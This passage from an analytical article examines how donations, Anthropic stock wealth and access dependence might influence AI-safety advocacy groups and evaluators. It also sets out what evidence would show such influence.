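Leicht wants donors to keep giving, but to spread the money across many organisations with different politics. He advises those who believe in an AI pause to fund groups that call for one. He also thinks that once a group has found a message politicians want to use, extra money soon stops helping and mostly buys advertisements in expensive contests. His advice seems reasonable for people who want a halt, because their problem in Congress is that hardly anyone has worked out how a senator from Ohio, for example, would defend one.

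### Who depends on whom

The stock listing could make all these sums look small. If 200 Anthropic employees each gave $1 million from their shares to political groups, the total would be $200 million, more than three times what Public First says it spent on the midterms. The money won't all support the same policies. Leicht has spoken to many potential donors and finds their views astonishingly varied, from wanting to lock down the laboratories to wanting every model tested in public use.

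These donors do, though, share an interest in Anthropic's share price, which a halt to frontier training would presumably lower. An organisation that depends on gifts of Anthropic stock would lose income if it campaigned for a halt and won, and its director can see this without any donor pointing it out.

The financial interest predates Anthropic's listing. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, led the company's first investment round in 2021, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz took part. Both were already among the biggest funders of AI safety. Moskovitz has funded the Center for AI Safety through Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Tallinn helped found the Future of Life Institute and has supported the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for an international halt.

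An early investor in Anthropic has paid people who want to shut down its main business, and the Center for AI Safety led a public attack on the company the day before it sold shares. A simple theory in which funders buy agreement can't explain either. Money may have more effect on groups nearer the middle of the debate, where the choice between asking for a waiting period and asking for a halt is close and a director could go either way without feeling bought.

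Evaluators can depend on AI companies for access as well as money. METR has said it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. It can't investigate a company that refuses it access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. Anthropic's draft would have added a financial reason, because developers could have paid the evaluators who were checking them.

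The same questions apply to groups on the other side. The Future of Life Institute's largest gift was cryptocurrency worth hundreds of millions of dollars from Vitalik Buterin in 2021. Its budget therefore doesn't depend on AI shares, but much of its money came from one participant in this debate. Organisations that warn of extinction also find it easier to raise money when people are frightened. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has advised xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for a salary of one dollar. A critic could say that an adviser to a competitor helped organise an attack on Anthropic when it would do the most damage.

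That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't make the attack wrong, because Anthropic did give up its promise to pause unilaterally.

### What would count as evidence

Anthropic has an interest in the debate because it plainly gains if Congress chooses rules it can meet. Its money has influence only if recipients behave differently because of it. Whether stopping would make people safer depends on how hard alignment is and what rivals would do, not on Anthropic's interest or influence. The leaked draft served Anthropic's interests, though Amodei could still be right about the courts. The draft seems to have had almost no influence on the safety groups, who began attacking it within days and continued until the company backed down.

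Good evidence of influence would include emails in which a donor asks a group to drop a demand, or accounts from former staff of managers suppressing a proposal for a halt to avoid upsetting anyone. It would also be good evidence if a funded group condemned OpenAI for something it excused in Anthropic, or changed its position soon after a large gift while similar groups without the money did not. Agreement between a donor and a recipient is much weaker evidence, because people mostly give to those they already agree with.

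The new Congress may provide a way to test whether money from Anthropic's employees influences advocacy groups' positions. Americans for Responsible Innovation has publicly opposed a federal bill to override state laws. Suppose Anthropic supports another such bill in 2027, after its newly rich employees have given heavily to Public First, and the network's groups support the bill while comparable groups without that money oppose it. Influence would be a natural explanation, but these groups rejected the earlier bill partly because they expected better terms later. Someone would first have to compare the two bills to check whether the terms had improved.
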